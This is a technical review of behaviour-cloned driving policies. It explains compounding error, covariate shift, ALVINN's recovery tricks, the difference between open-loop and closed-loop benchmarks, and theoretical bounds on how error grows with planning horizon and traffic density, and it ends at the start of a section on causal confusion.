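# Compounding errors and causal confusion in behaviour-cloned driving policies, and how they depend on planning horizon and traffic density

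## How a driving policy is cloned and tested

Behaviour cloning teaches a computer to drive from recordings of someone else driving. The recordings pair what the car observed at each moment with what the driver did, and a neural network learns, by supervised learning, to predict the driver's action from the observation. Behaviour cloning is the dominant way to train the driving software of autonomous vehicles, according to *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the alternatives.

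A cloned network can predict human driving well on recordings it wasn't trained on and still drive badly. One reason is compounding error, in which small mistakes change the car's position and therefore what the network observes next, which can make further mistakes more likely. Another is causal confusion, in which the network relies on an input that correlates with the driver's action in the recordings but doesn't cause it. An example would be a network that brakes because the brake light on the dashboard is on. It is hard to establish whether these problems get worse on longer drives and in denser traffic, partly because "longer" and "denser" can each mean at least three things.

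### The objective and what it leaves out

The trained network is a policy, a function that turns what the car observes into an action. The driver it copies is called the expert, and is either a human or a scripted simulator driver with full information about the scene. Observations may be camera images or a bird's-eye drawing of the road, usually with the car's own speed. The action is a control command (steering, throttle, brake) or a short path for the car to follow. Demonstration data is a long list of observations paired with the expert's actions. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents the nuPlan dataset, which holds 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

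Write $s_i$ for the $i$-th recorded observation, $a_i$ for what the expert did there, and $N$ for the number of pairs. As Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, cloning chooses the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

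where $\ell$ is a penalty for getting the action wrong. It is typically the squared error when actions are continuous, and cross-entropy when the policy picks from a fixed menu.

The training loss is averaged over situations the expert visited, which follow a distribution $d_E$. When the policy drives, its own actions affect which situations it meets, so these follow a different distribution, $d_\theta$. This difference is called covariate shift. Safe driving depends on what the policy does under $d_\theta$, but training reduces the expected loss only under $d_E$ and does not penalise the policy for what it would do in situations the expert never encountered.

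Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second down a straight lane, and the policy picks a steering angle ten times a second. The human drivers in the data stayed within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre. The policy steers slightly too far right and leaves the car pointing one degree off line. One step later, the car has moved less than 2 centimetres sideways. The view ahead nearly matches one in the data where the human held the wheel straight, so the policy holds it straight too. After one second the car is 17 centimetres off centre, near the edge of what the data covers, and after two seconds it is 35 centimetres off. No recording shows what a human did from there. The policy still outputs a steering angle, extrapolating from the nearest examples, and in most of those the wheel is straight. If that angle is wrong, the next view is even less like the data.

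The error does not necessarily grow, because a network that generalises well may steer back and correct the deviation. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation*, which proposes a search for corrective actions while the car is driving, starts from the stronger claim that cloning provides no mechanism for recovery. This is true of the training objective, but whether a particular network recovers anyway has to be tested by experiment, though theorists have proved bounds on how fast the error can grow.

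### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

The problem is about as old as neural-network driving. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), took a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser range-finder image, and chose among 45 steering curvatures. Its training data was 1,200 computer-generated road images. The generator varied the van's position relative to the road centre, so the data included off-centre views without extra work.

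The network received a signal for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and had to output the corresponding signal for the current image. The two nearly always agree, so the network could have scored well by copying the input to the output. Pomerleau prevented this by giving that input random values early in training.

The next step was to train on live human driving. There was already a warning in the 1989 paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the road centre after a mistake. A human who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates this. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the solution, with which ALVINN learned to steer in under five minutes by watching a human driver. Software shifted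 each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, moving nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective correct. This produced 14 extra views, as if from a van up to 1.75 metres out of place, each paired with the human's steering direction, adjusted for the displacement.

On a long straight stretch of road, the network could also forget curves and learn always to steer straight ahead. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a working set of 200 scenes. Each new batch of 15 replaced the 10 on which the network's error was lowest and 5 picked at random. Training took about 50 of these rounds, while a person drove at roughly 4 miles per hour. The network could then drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed, for up to half a mile on roads ranging from a dirt track to a two-lane highway.

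The trick works because the right steering correction can be calculated from geometry when the van is, say, half a metre too far left. The right response to a driver in the next lane whom the policy has just cut off is much less obvious to calculate. Other traffic also caused ALVINN a simpler problem. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports that the network saw few if any passing cars in a typical four-minute training run and could drive erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau again used synthetic data, enlarging the training set with a model of how such rare scenes look. With this addition, a network trained on a two-mile stretch of highway drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

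### Testing on recordings and testing by driving

In its first tests, ALVINN's predicted curvature was within two units of the correct one for about 90% of new simulated images. ALVINN then drove for several miles on a simulated road, and later along a 400-metre path through real woods at half a metre per second. Checking predictions on fixed images is an open-loop test, because the predictions don't affect which image comes next. Only a closed-loop test, such as driving, can reveal covariate shift, because the policy's actions then determine what it observes next. A stretch of closed-loop driving is called a rollout.

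Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a cloned network, with a planner that follows the lane's centre line and sets its speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula based on the gap to the car ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in the open-loop test and the IDM planner scored 0.30. In the closed-loop test, among cars that repeated their recorded motion, UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and the IDM planner scored 0.73.

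The open-loop score rewards closeness to the human's path, while the closed-loop score combines safety, legality, progress and comfort, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.68 does not measure compounding error. The change of order is more informative. Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, which persisted even though UrbanDriver's training, like ALVINN's, included altered copies of the expert's paths. They also trained a version on Las Vegas alone. Its open-loop score was 0.91 in Las Vegas and 0.57 in Boston, but the gap was much smaller in closed loop, where it scored 0.57 and 0.49.

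Closed-loop tests differ in how other road users behave. In log replay, they repeat their recorded motion regardless of what the policy does. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it. Reactive traffic avoids some of these false collisions. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded motion. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, finds that imitation-based planners score 85 to 90 points out of 100 in log replay but have difficulty adapting to IDM traffic.

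That difficulty may partly reflect unrealistic traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) swapped the IDM cars that interact most closely with the policy's car for learned ones that drive more like humans. As a check, it also scored the recorded human driving, which got 94.25 among the learned cars and 75.86 among IDM cars. Replayed driving cannot adapt to other cars, so some loss is expected whenever they depart from the recording. Still, if good human driving loses that much, a policy's low score in IDM traffic is weak evidence that the policy is at fault.

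The measures themselves need some care. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) give standard definitions in *Waymax*, a simulator built on recorded traffic:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Average displacement error | Distance between the car's position and its recorded position at the same moment, averaged over all moments |
| Collision | The outlines of two road users overlap when seen from above |
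| Off-road | The car crosses the edge of the road |
| Route progress | Distance driven along the route, divided by the distance the human drove |

Collision and off-road rates are the shares of drives, or of vehicles, with a collision or an off-road event. Studies define "success rate" differently. Peng and colleagues use the share of scenarios with a score above zero, which rules out severe collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and barely moving. Other studies count a success when the car reaches its goal.

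Displacement error is the easiest of these to misread, because a car can drive well without following the human's path. In the comparison in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), Gigaflow, a policy trained by reinforcement learning among copies of itself, strays 5.87 metres on average from the recorded path and still scores 99.16%. A displacement error that grows over a rollout therefore does not by itself show that the driving is getting worse.

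### Three planning horizons

"Planning horizon" can refer to any of three durations. The rollout horizon is how long the policy drives before it is scored. Waymax scenarios last nine seconds, but the first second only provides context, so the policy drives for eight. Plan length is how far ahead each predicted path reaches. The replanning interval is how long the car follows a path before a new one replaces it. For example, a policy might output a four-second path and replace it after a tenth of a second. The far end of a long plan is harder to predict, but the car may never drive that part.

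The replanning period is how long the car follows a predicted path before the policy predicts again. In nuPlan-R it is a tenth of a second. *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) notes that neural planners usually run at a fixed high frequency like this, and argues for a more flexible schedule. Roboticists measure the replanning period in actions per query and call it the execution horizon. They also use the term "open-loop execution" for a robot carrying out several actions without looking again, which is unrelated to open-loop testing.

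The replanning period determines how many decisions a rollout contains. Eight seconds of driving takes 80 decisions if the policy replans every tenth of a second, but only 8 if it replans once a second. Fewer decisions should mean fewer occasions for errors to compound, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) identifies as a common argument for long execution horizons. However, a car that replans once a second at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres without responding to anything new. Replanning also does not guarantee recovery from an error. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that, in experiments on policies that output several actions at a time, replanning frequently stopped a deviation from growing but rarely made it reliably shrink.

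Studies use "horizon" to mean different things. Theorems about compounding error usually define it as a number of decisions, driving benchmarks mostly fix the rollout length in seconds, and robotics work varies the replanning period. A result about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

### Three traffic densities

Traffic density is also measured in different ways. Traffic engineers define it as the number of vehicles per length of road, such as per kilometre of lane. Tests of driving policies tend to use other measures, such as a simulator's traffic setting. The NoCrash benchmark, from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), uses empty, regular and dense settings. These rank traffic levels but do not show how much denser "dense" is than "regular" on any given street.

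Traffic density can also be measured by the number of vehicles the learned policy controls. Sisask and colleagues place 32 of them in a square 200 metres on a side, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians on fixed paths. That is 800 policy-controlled vehicles per square kilometre, but converting this to vehicles per kilometre of road requires knowing how much road the square contains. Each added vehicle increases crowding and can also make the policy's mistakes, which then affect what the other vehicles observe. A simulator's "dense" setting, by contrast, has one learned driver among scripted ones. Sisask and colleagues trained their policies by reinforcement learning, so their work illustrates the measure but provides no evidence about cloning.

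The evidence again depends on what "dense" means. A finding that cloned policies crash more in a "dense" setting does not show what happens when cloned policies drive more of the cars. The number of cars that can respond to the policy may also be far below the number in view. In nuPlan-R, for example, only a selected group reacts, and the rest are replayed.

Collision rates are often calculated as the percentage of vehicles that collide in each scene, averaged over scenes. One collision then counts as 50% in a scene with two vehicles and as 2.5% in a scene with forty. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) identifies this bias towards sparse scenes and also reports the percentage of all vehicles, pooled across scenes, that collide. The choice of averaging method can change how strongly collisions appear to depend on density, even when the driving is the same.

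## What theory proves about error growth over time

Theorems about compounding error bound how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can do over a drive of $T$ decisions. Depending on the assumptions, this bound grows linearly, quadratically or exponentially with $T$. Most of these theorems are not specific to driving, so much of the difficulty is working out which assumptions a cloned driving policy satisfies.

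### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the ceiling for a cloned policy grows with the square of the drive's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the theorem in the following form. Every decision has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when the policy $\pi$ makes all $T$ decisions, and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then

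$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Imagine that the policy and the expert start from the same place and have the same luck from then on, with the same traffic lights and the same gusts of wind. The two drives are identical until the policy picks a different action. Up to that moment the policy is in situations that the expert meets, so its error rate on the expert's drives still applies. If $p_i$ is the chance of a disagreement at step $i$ of the expert's drive, the chance that the two drives have separated by step $t$ is at most $p_1 + \dots + p_t$. After they separate, the recordings guarantee nothing, and the worst case is an extra cost of 1 at every step. The total extra cost is therefore at most

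$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i \;=\; T \cdot T\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and departs from the expert once in a thousand decisions, so $\epsilon = 0.001$. The table gives the number of extra bad decisions under three assumptions.

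| Drive | $T$ | Each mistake spoils one step ($T\epsilon$) | The first mistake spoils the rest of the drive | Ceiling ($T^2\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 60 seconds | 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

The fourth column follows an informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), in which the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and ruins the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Tripling the length of the drive multiplies the extra cost by 3 if mistakes are isolated, by about 8 if the first one ruins the rest of the drive, and by 9 at the ceiling. The ceiling is a worst case, and a policy with this error rate may do far better. Beyond 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds, the ceiling is also uninformative, because $T^2\epsilon$ exceeds $T$, the largest possible cost.

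Quadratic growth occurs in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts a sequence and receives its own previous output as input. A simple case that fits their formula is a program that should keep repeating one of two symbols but accidentally switches with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. After a switch, it repeats the wrong symbol until it happens to switch again. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it makes 17.7 mistakes on average in 200 steps, compared with 0.2 if it received the correct previous symbol each time. A driving policy that receives its own last braking command and mostly repeats it can prolong a mistake in much the same way.

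Ross and Bagnell also constructed an imitation problem with quadratic growth, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves it perfectly after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ can do, but not that cloning would produce such a policy. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives more practical evidence, describing a policy cloned to steer in a racing video game. The policy failed three or four times a lap, and overfitting was not the problem, because its error on held-out images was close to its error on the training images.

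The theorem describes compounding only if $\epsilon$ is measured on the expert's drives. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates it with $\epsilon$ averaged over the situations that the policy meets in its own driving. The inequality remains true, but if each disagreement counts as 1, the total is then exactly $T\epsilon$ by definition. The quadratic growth arises because cloning controls mistakes on the expert's drives, while the total counts mistakes on the policy's own drives.

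### When mistakes can be undone

The quadratic bound allows for every mistake being final. In driving many are not, and Ross and colleagues prove a second bound that takes this into account. Let the policy make one decision and then hand the wheel to the expert for the rest of the drive. Let $u$ be the most that this one decision can add to the total cost, compared with letting the expert make it too. Then

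$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the disagreement rate on the policy's own drives. The proof moves the handover back one step at a time. At the start the expert makes every decision, then the policy makes the first one, then the first two, and so on. Each move adds at most $u$, and adds nothing if the policy would have done what the expert does. After $T$ moves the policy makes every decision, and the sum is at most $uT\epsilon$.

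If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, a property called recoverability, $u$ stays about the same however long the drive is, and the bound grows linearly with $T$. Ross and colleagues show that it is sufficient for the influence of the starting situation to fade exponentially, at some rate $\delta$ per step, when the expert drives. Then $u$ is of the order of $1/(1-e^{-\delta})$, which for $\delta = 0.05$ is about 20 steps, or two seconds at ten decisions a second. If some mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic.

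A human driver can correct a slight oversteer in an empty lane within a couple of seconds, but cannot undo a collision. Since $u$ is a maximum over all the situations that the policy reaches, a single situation in which a mistake is irreversible is enough to make it large. A typical value might describe ordinary driving better than the maximum does.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, calculate the effect of individual steering errors. Their expert is a controller that repeatedly uses a model of the car to find the steering sequence with the lowest cost over a short horizon. They replace its first steering command with the learned policy's choice, let the controller plan the remaining steps as well as it can, and record how much the total cost rises. Errors of equal size can raise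 the cost by very different amounts, for example when one occurs in a sharp curve or near the car's steering limits. In simple conditions, the increase from a small error grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the increase to a quarter. The work covers path following without other traffic, where small errors are usually easy to correct.

Recoverability describes what the expert could do from a bad position, and cloning does not necessarily teach the policy to do the same. If the recordings contain no recoveries, $\epsilon$ on the policy's own drives can be large even though $u$ is small. This problem motivated DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert labels situations from the policy's own driving.

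The ceiling is much lower for a policy that recovers by itself. Bagnell suggests treating $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can have effects, rather than the full number of decisions. Suppose the policy always recovers from a mistake within $k$ decisions and returns to familiar situations. Each mistake then affects at most about $k$ steps, so the ceiling is roughly $kT\epsilon$. With $k = 50$, or five seconds, the ceiling for the 60-second drive in the table falls from 360 to 30. Over an hour, such a policy's errors add up more as they would over many short drives in a row.

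### The three regimes

Spencer and colleagues connect the two bounds. They ask how much more often the policy meets a situation than the expert does, and write $C$ for the largest such ratio. If a kind of situation makes up 0.1% of the expert's driving and 0.5% of the policy's, then $C$ is at least 5. An error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's drives can become at most $C\epsilon$ on the policy's. Putting this into the bound with $u$ gives

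$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

with $\epsilon$ again taken from the expert's drives. Growth is quadratic at first and becomes linear when $T$ passes $Cu$. With $u = 20$ and $C = 5$ the change comes after 100 decisions, or ten seconds. For a 60-second drive with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the ceiling is then 60 instead of 360. With $C = 100$ the change comes only after 200 seconds. An eight-second Waymax rollout at ten decisions a second would end before it in both cases.

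Spencer and colleagues use $C$ to sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the set of policies that training can produce includes the expert, so enough data brings $\epsilon$ to zero and leaves no errors to compound. In the hard regime, training can't reproduce the expert, and the policy can reach situations that the expert never visits. This makes $C$ infinite, and the worst case stays at $T^2\epsilon$ unless the expert gives further help. In what they call the Goldilocks regime, training can't reproduce the expert either, but the expert visits every situation that the policy reaches, at least occasionally, so $C$ is finite.

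They speculate that this middle regime is relatively common in real applications. They also found that popular imitation learning benchmarks belong to the easy regime, where plain cloning does very well, so good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence about driving.

It is hard to say whether $C$ is finite in any useful sense for driving. Human drivers sometimes drift towards the kerb, but perhaps never at the angle and speed that a faulty policy would. $C$ may also depend on $T$, since a longer drive gives the policy more time to get into unusual situations. If $C$ grows with $T$, the term $TCu\epsilon$ is no longer linear in $T$.

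None of these quantities depends on why the policy errs. A policy that relies on a misleading input could have the same $\epsilon$ and $C$ as one that was trained on too few examples. Spencer and colleagues similarly argue that what is called causal confusion is mostly covariate shift.

### How the amount of data changes the answer

The bounds above treat $\epsilon$ as fixed, although it depends on how much data the policy had. Rajaraman and colleagues instead bound the extra cost in terms of the number of recorded drives, $n$. For a deterministic expert and a world with $S$ distinct situations, they prove that the expected extra cost of cloning is at most on the order of $ST^2/n$. They also prove that no algorithm has a better guarantee in general, even if it can query the expert during its own drives. In situations that never came up, an algorithm has no information about the expert's action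 or about where any action leads.

On this account, the quadratic growth comes partly from not knowing how the world responds, and is not specific to cloning. When an algorithm has an exact model of that response, Rajaraman and colleagues can lower the upper bound to the order of $ST^{3/2}/n$. For 600 decisions, this is about 24 times smaller than the quadratic bound, if the constants are equal.

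A 2024 result by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra is much more favourable to cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises it as showing that a longer horizon may do no harm if training minimises the log loss. This loss, also called cross-entropy, is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the expert did. The total error still grows with the length of the drive, but only because a longer drive has more steps.

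A simplified version of the argument uses a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert. Training discards every policy that disagrees with any recorded action. Consider a policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of drives. It survives $n$ independent recorded drives with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. There are $|\Pi|$ policies, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every survivor has $p \le \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The surviving policy drives exactly like the expert except in a fraction $p$ of drives, and in those it can lose at most $T$. Hence

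$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le T\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

which is linear in $T$ as long as $|\Pi|$ doesn't depend on $T$. It does not if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural driving policies generally do. If the policy could follow a separate rule at each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ would itself grow in proportion to $T$ and the ceiling would be quadratic again. This accounts for the apparent conflict with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, in which what the expert does at one step need not help the learner at another.

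The linear bound is also compatible with the $T^2\epsilon$ bound, because $\epsilon$ falls as $T$ rises when the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Each step of a longer recording then helps the policy learn how to act at the others.

Because $n$ counts drives rather than hours, the effect of drive length depends on whether the number of drives or the total hours are fixed. With 100,000 drives, a set of $2^{1000}$ policies and $\delta = 0.01$, the ceiling is 1.4 bad decisions for 20-second drives and 4.2 for 60-second drives, so tripling the length triples the ceiling. With the total fixed at nuPlan's 1,282 hours, there are about 231,000 drives of 20 seconds or 77,000 of 60 seconds. The ceilings are then 0.6 and 5.4, so tripling the length raises the ceiling ninefold. A neural network can represent vastly more than $2^{1000}$ policies, so only the ratios are meaningful here.

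Cloning a stochastic expert, who may act differently in the same situation, also takes more data. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at the start of each drive to choose between two lanes, where one lane has a cost of 1 per step and the other has a cost of 0. A policy cloned from $n$ drives typically gets the lane probabilities wrong by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which changes the expected cost by about $T/(2\sqrt{n})$. To keep that change below a fixed amount, $n$ has to grow with $T^2$, but only with $T$ for a deterministic expert under the previous bound.

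The coin example is consistent with the proof by Rajaraman and colleagues of an upper bound that falls almost as fast as $1/n$ even for stochastic experts, because their bound applies to an average over possible datasets. Some datasets overrepresent the worse lane and others the better one. These errors cancel across many datasets, but a developer with only one dataset can't count on that.

### Continuous steering and exponential growth

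All of these bounds treat each decision as either right or wrong. That suits a policy that chooses from a fixed set of options, as ALVINN did with its 45 steering curvatures. But steering angles are continuous, and a policy that outputs 2.01 degrees where the human steered 2.00 counts as wrong. Nearly every decision is then a mistake, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the $T^2\epsilon$ bound is useless.

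Simchowitz and colleagues show that, from $n$ noise-free examples of a function that does not change too abruptly, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right value, but its probability of being exactly right can still be zero. Rounding steering angles to a fixed set of values doesn't help in the worst case, because the rounding error can also compound.

A better question for continuous actions is what happens to a small deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues call a system stable, in a strong sense, if the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially, by a factor $\rho < 1$ per step apart from a constant $K$. Suppose the car under the control of the learned policy is stable in this sense, and the policy's action changes at most $L$ times as fast as the situation does. Then the extra cost is at most

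$$\frac{K}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

times the sum of the policy's action errors along the expert's drives. With $K = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$ the multiplier is 30, however long the drive. For a fixed average action error, growth is linear.

A cloned policy may be unstable even when the expert is stable. The core of the proof is a small example with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and two possible worlds that have different dynamics and different experts. In the relevant demonstrations $x$ is always zero, and these demonstrations look identical in both worlds. The policy can learn the correct response to $y$, but it must also respond somehow when $x$ deviates from zero, and the demonstrations contain no information about how it should.

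Let $a$ be the strength of its response. For one choice of the example's parameters, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.5 + a$ in one world and by $a - 0.875$ in the other. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $a < -0.5$ in the first world and $a > -0.125$ in the second, so no value of $a$ works in both. The best compromise, $a \approx -0.31$, makes the deviation grow by about 19% per step in either world, or roughly 31-fold in 20 steps.

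A policy that did nothing would be safe, because both worlds are stable when left alone. In one of them, that stability depends on a coupling between $x$ and $y$. A policy that imitates the expert well along the demonstrated path copies the expert's response to $y$, which cancels the coupling and removes the protection it provided.

The full theorem adds a curved function that the policy can only learn approximately, and this error causes the initial deviation in $x$. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the rate at which supervised learning can reduce the action error with $n$ demonstrations. The extra cost in the worse world is then at least a constant times $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, until it reaches a cap. For $T = 200$ decisions, $1.05^T$ is about 17,000. The 1.05 comes from the constructed example and is not an estimate for cars.

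The result holds for any training method that uses only recorded data, provided that the policy responds smoothly to the current situation and any randomness in its actions doesn't depend on that situation. An ordinary neural network trained to minimise squared error usually meets both conditions. Simchowitz and colleagues also consider dynamics that are unstable without the expert's control. In that case the lower bound grows like $2^T$, again up to a cap, and applies to every kind of policy if the state has enough dimensions.

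They also prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's control is stable and the recorded situations are spread smoothly in every direction. For a fixed average action error, the ceiling then grows no faster than $T^2$. In the two-coordinate example, such data would include deviations in $x$ and the expert's responses to them, which would reveal what $a$ should be. Random disturbances during the demonstrations can spread the data this way. ALVINN's shifted camera views served a similar purpose, at least for sideways displacement.

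In an experiment on an adversarial system built for the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the learned policies controlled the system worse as training went on, even as their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Choosing a saved version of the network by held-out error would therefore have led to a bad choice. Random actions produced larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate, and random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies. Because the system was adversarial, the experiment confirms that the mechanism is real but does not show how often it occurs on roads.

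### What action chunking changes

Action chunking means carrying out several predicted actions before predicting again. With chunks of $k$ actions, the policy makes $T/k$ predictions instead of $T$.

The quadratic bound gives no support for the idea that fewer predictions mean less compounding. A chunk is wrong if any of its $k$ actions is wrong, so its error rate can be as high as $k\epsilon$. A wrong chunk can also cost $k$ steps instead of one. With $T/k$ chunks, the ceiling is

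$$k \cdot \left(\frac{T}{k}\right)^2 \cdot k\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$$

which is what it was before. In practice $\epsilon$ may go up, since the later actions in a chunk are harder to predict.

Chunking can also help by keeping the policy from reacting to its own deviations at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute its success in their experiment to the stability of the system during each chunk. Suppose a deviation grows by 30% on steps when the policy reacts to it and shrinks by 10% on steps when it doesn't. A policy that reacts at every step multiplies the deviation by more than 4,000 over 32 steps. If it reacts only at the start of each eight-step chunk, the deviation changes by a factor of $1.3 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.62$ per chunk and shrinks toward zero. Three-step chunks would be slightly too short, since the factor would be $1.3 \times 0.9^2 \approx 1.05$.

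In the experiment, Simchowitz and colleagues compared ordinary cloning with Diffusion Policy, a method that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Diffusion Policy deviated less than ordinary cloning, and it improved further when it carried out its actions in chunks of four or eight. Neither Diffusion Policy nor chunking satisfies the conditions of the $1.05^T$ theorem, because the randomness of a diffusion policy can depend on the situation and an action in the middle of a chunk depends on an earlier observation.

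A one-dimensional example shows why breaking those conditions can help. After action $a$, a deviation $x$ becomes either $\rho x + a$ or $-\rho x + a$, where $\rho$ is a known number above 1 and the sign is unknown but fixed. Any policy that responds to $x$ smoothly and in the same way each time will fail for one of the signs. A policy that alternates between $a = -\rho x$ and $a = \rho x$ succeeds for both, because one of the two actions cancels the deviation exactly. These examples show that more complicated policies can avoid compounding errors in particular cases, but they don't guarantee that such policies will do so in general.

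Steering also lacks the stability on which the argument for chunking depends. In the standard model that Vu and colleagues use, the car's sideways distance from its path, $e_y$, changes at the rate

$$\dot e_y = v_y + V_x e_\psi$$

where $v_y$ is the car's sideways velocity, $V_x$ its forward speed and $e_\psi$ its heading error in radians. Nothing in this equation pulls $e_y$ back to zero. A car that is parallel to its lane but half a metre off centre stays half a metre off centre when the wheel is straight. If it also points slightly away from the lane, it keeps drifting. A longer chunk then gives the deviation more time to grow instead of letting it fade.

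Many driving policies output a path, which a separate controller follows. The controller can keep the car close to the path, but the path may still lead away from the lane. The case for chunking is therefore weaker for keeping a car in its lane than for controlling a robot arm that settles by itself. Chunking may still reduce oscillation from repeated overcorrection, but it also slows reactions to other traffic.

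### Which assumptions fit human driving

The theorems do not contradict one another, because they hold different things fixed.

| What the theorem assumes | Worst-case growth with $T$ |
|---|---|
| Fixed error rate on the expert's drives, mistakes may be final | $T^2$ |
| Fixed error rate on the policy's own drives, expert can recover quickly | $T$ |
| Fixed number of demonstrations, deterministic expert, policy set contains the expert and shares parameters across steps | $T$ |
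| Continuous actions, smooth policy, narrow demonstrations | Exponential, up to a cap |
| Continuous actions, stable expert, well-spread demonstrations, fixed average action error | At most $T^2$ |

Human driving meets only some of the conditions for the linear result with fixed demonstrations. Driving policies share parameters across steps, but human drivers are not deterministic, especially when a dataset pools many of them, and the set of possible policies probably does not contain the human. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) lists differences in perception between robots and humans as a common reason a learner can't fully copy an expert. For example, a driver may slow down because a pedestrian makes eye contact, while the policy receives only a top-down drawing of the road. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and the paper argues that a learner must interact with its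 environment to find out which ones have serious consequences.

Driving also meets the conditions for exponential growth only in part. Steering is continuous, and human recordings are concentrated near the middle of the lane. But in the standard lateral model, with the wheel held straight, sideways drift grows steadily rather than exponentially. For small deviations, exponential growth would have to come from the policy's reactions, such as steering back too hard each time. Simchowitz and colleagues think such feedback between the system and an imperfect policy is the main difficulty in cloning generally, more than instability in the system itself. Large fleets may also record enough small deviations to teach the right corrections. Theory alone therefore does not determine how fast errors grow in driving, and measuring only linear growth would not refute any of the theorems.

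None of the bounds includes the number of other road users, but traffic could still affect the quantities they contain. Human actions may be harder to predict in a crowd, which raises $\epsilon$. Less free space leaves less room to correct a mistake, which raises $u$. Crowded scenes can also vary in more ways, so the policy may more often encounter scenes that the recordings barely cover, which raises $C$. These factors multiply $T$ in the bound $TCu\epsilon$, so if denser traffic raises any of them, the bound increases more steeply with the length of the drive. This is a reason to test density and horizon together, though a steeper bound does not mean that actual errors grow faster.

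## What causal confusion is, and whether it is a separate failure

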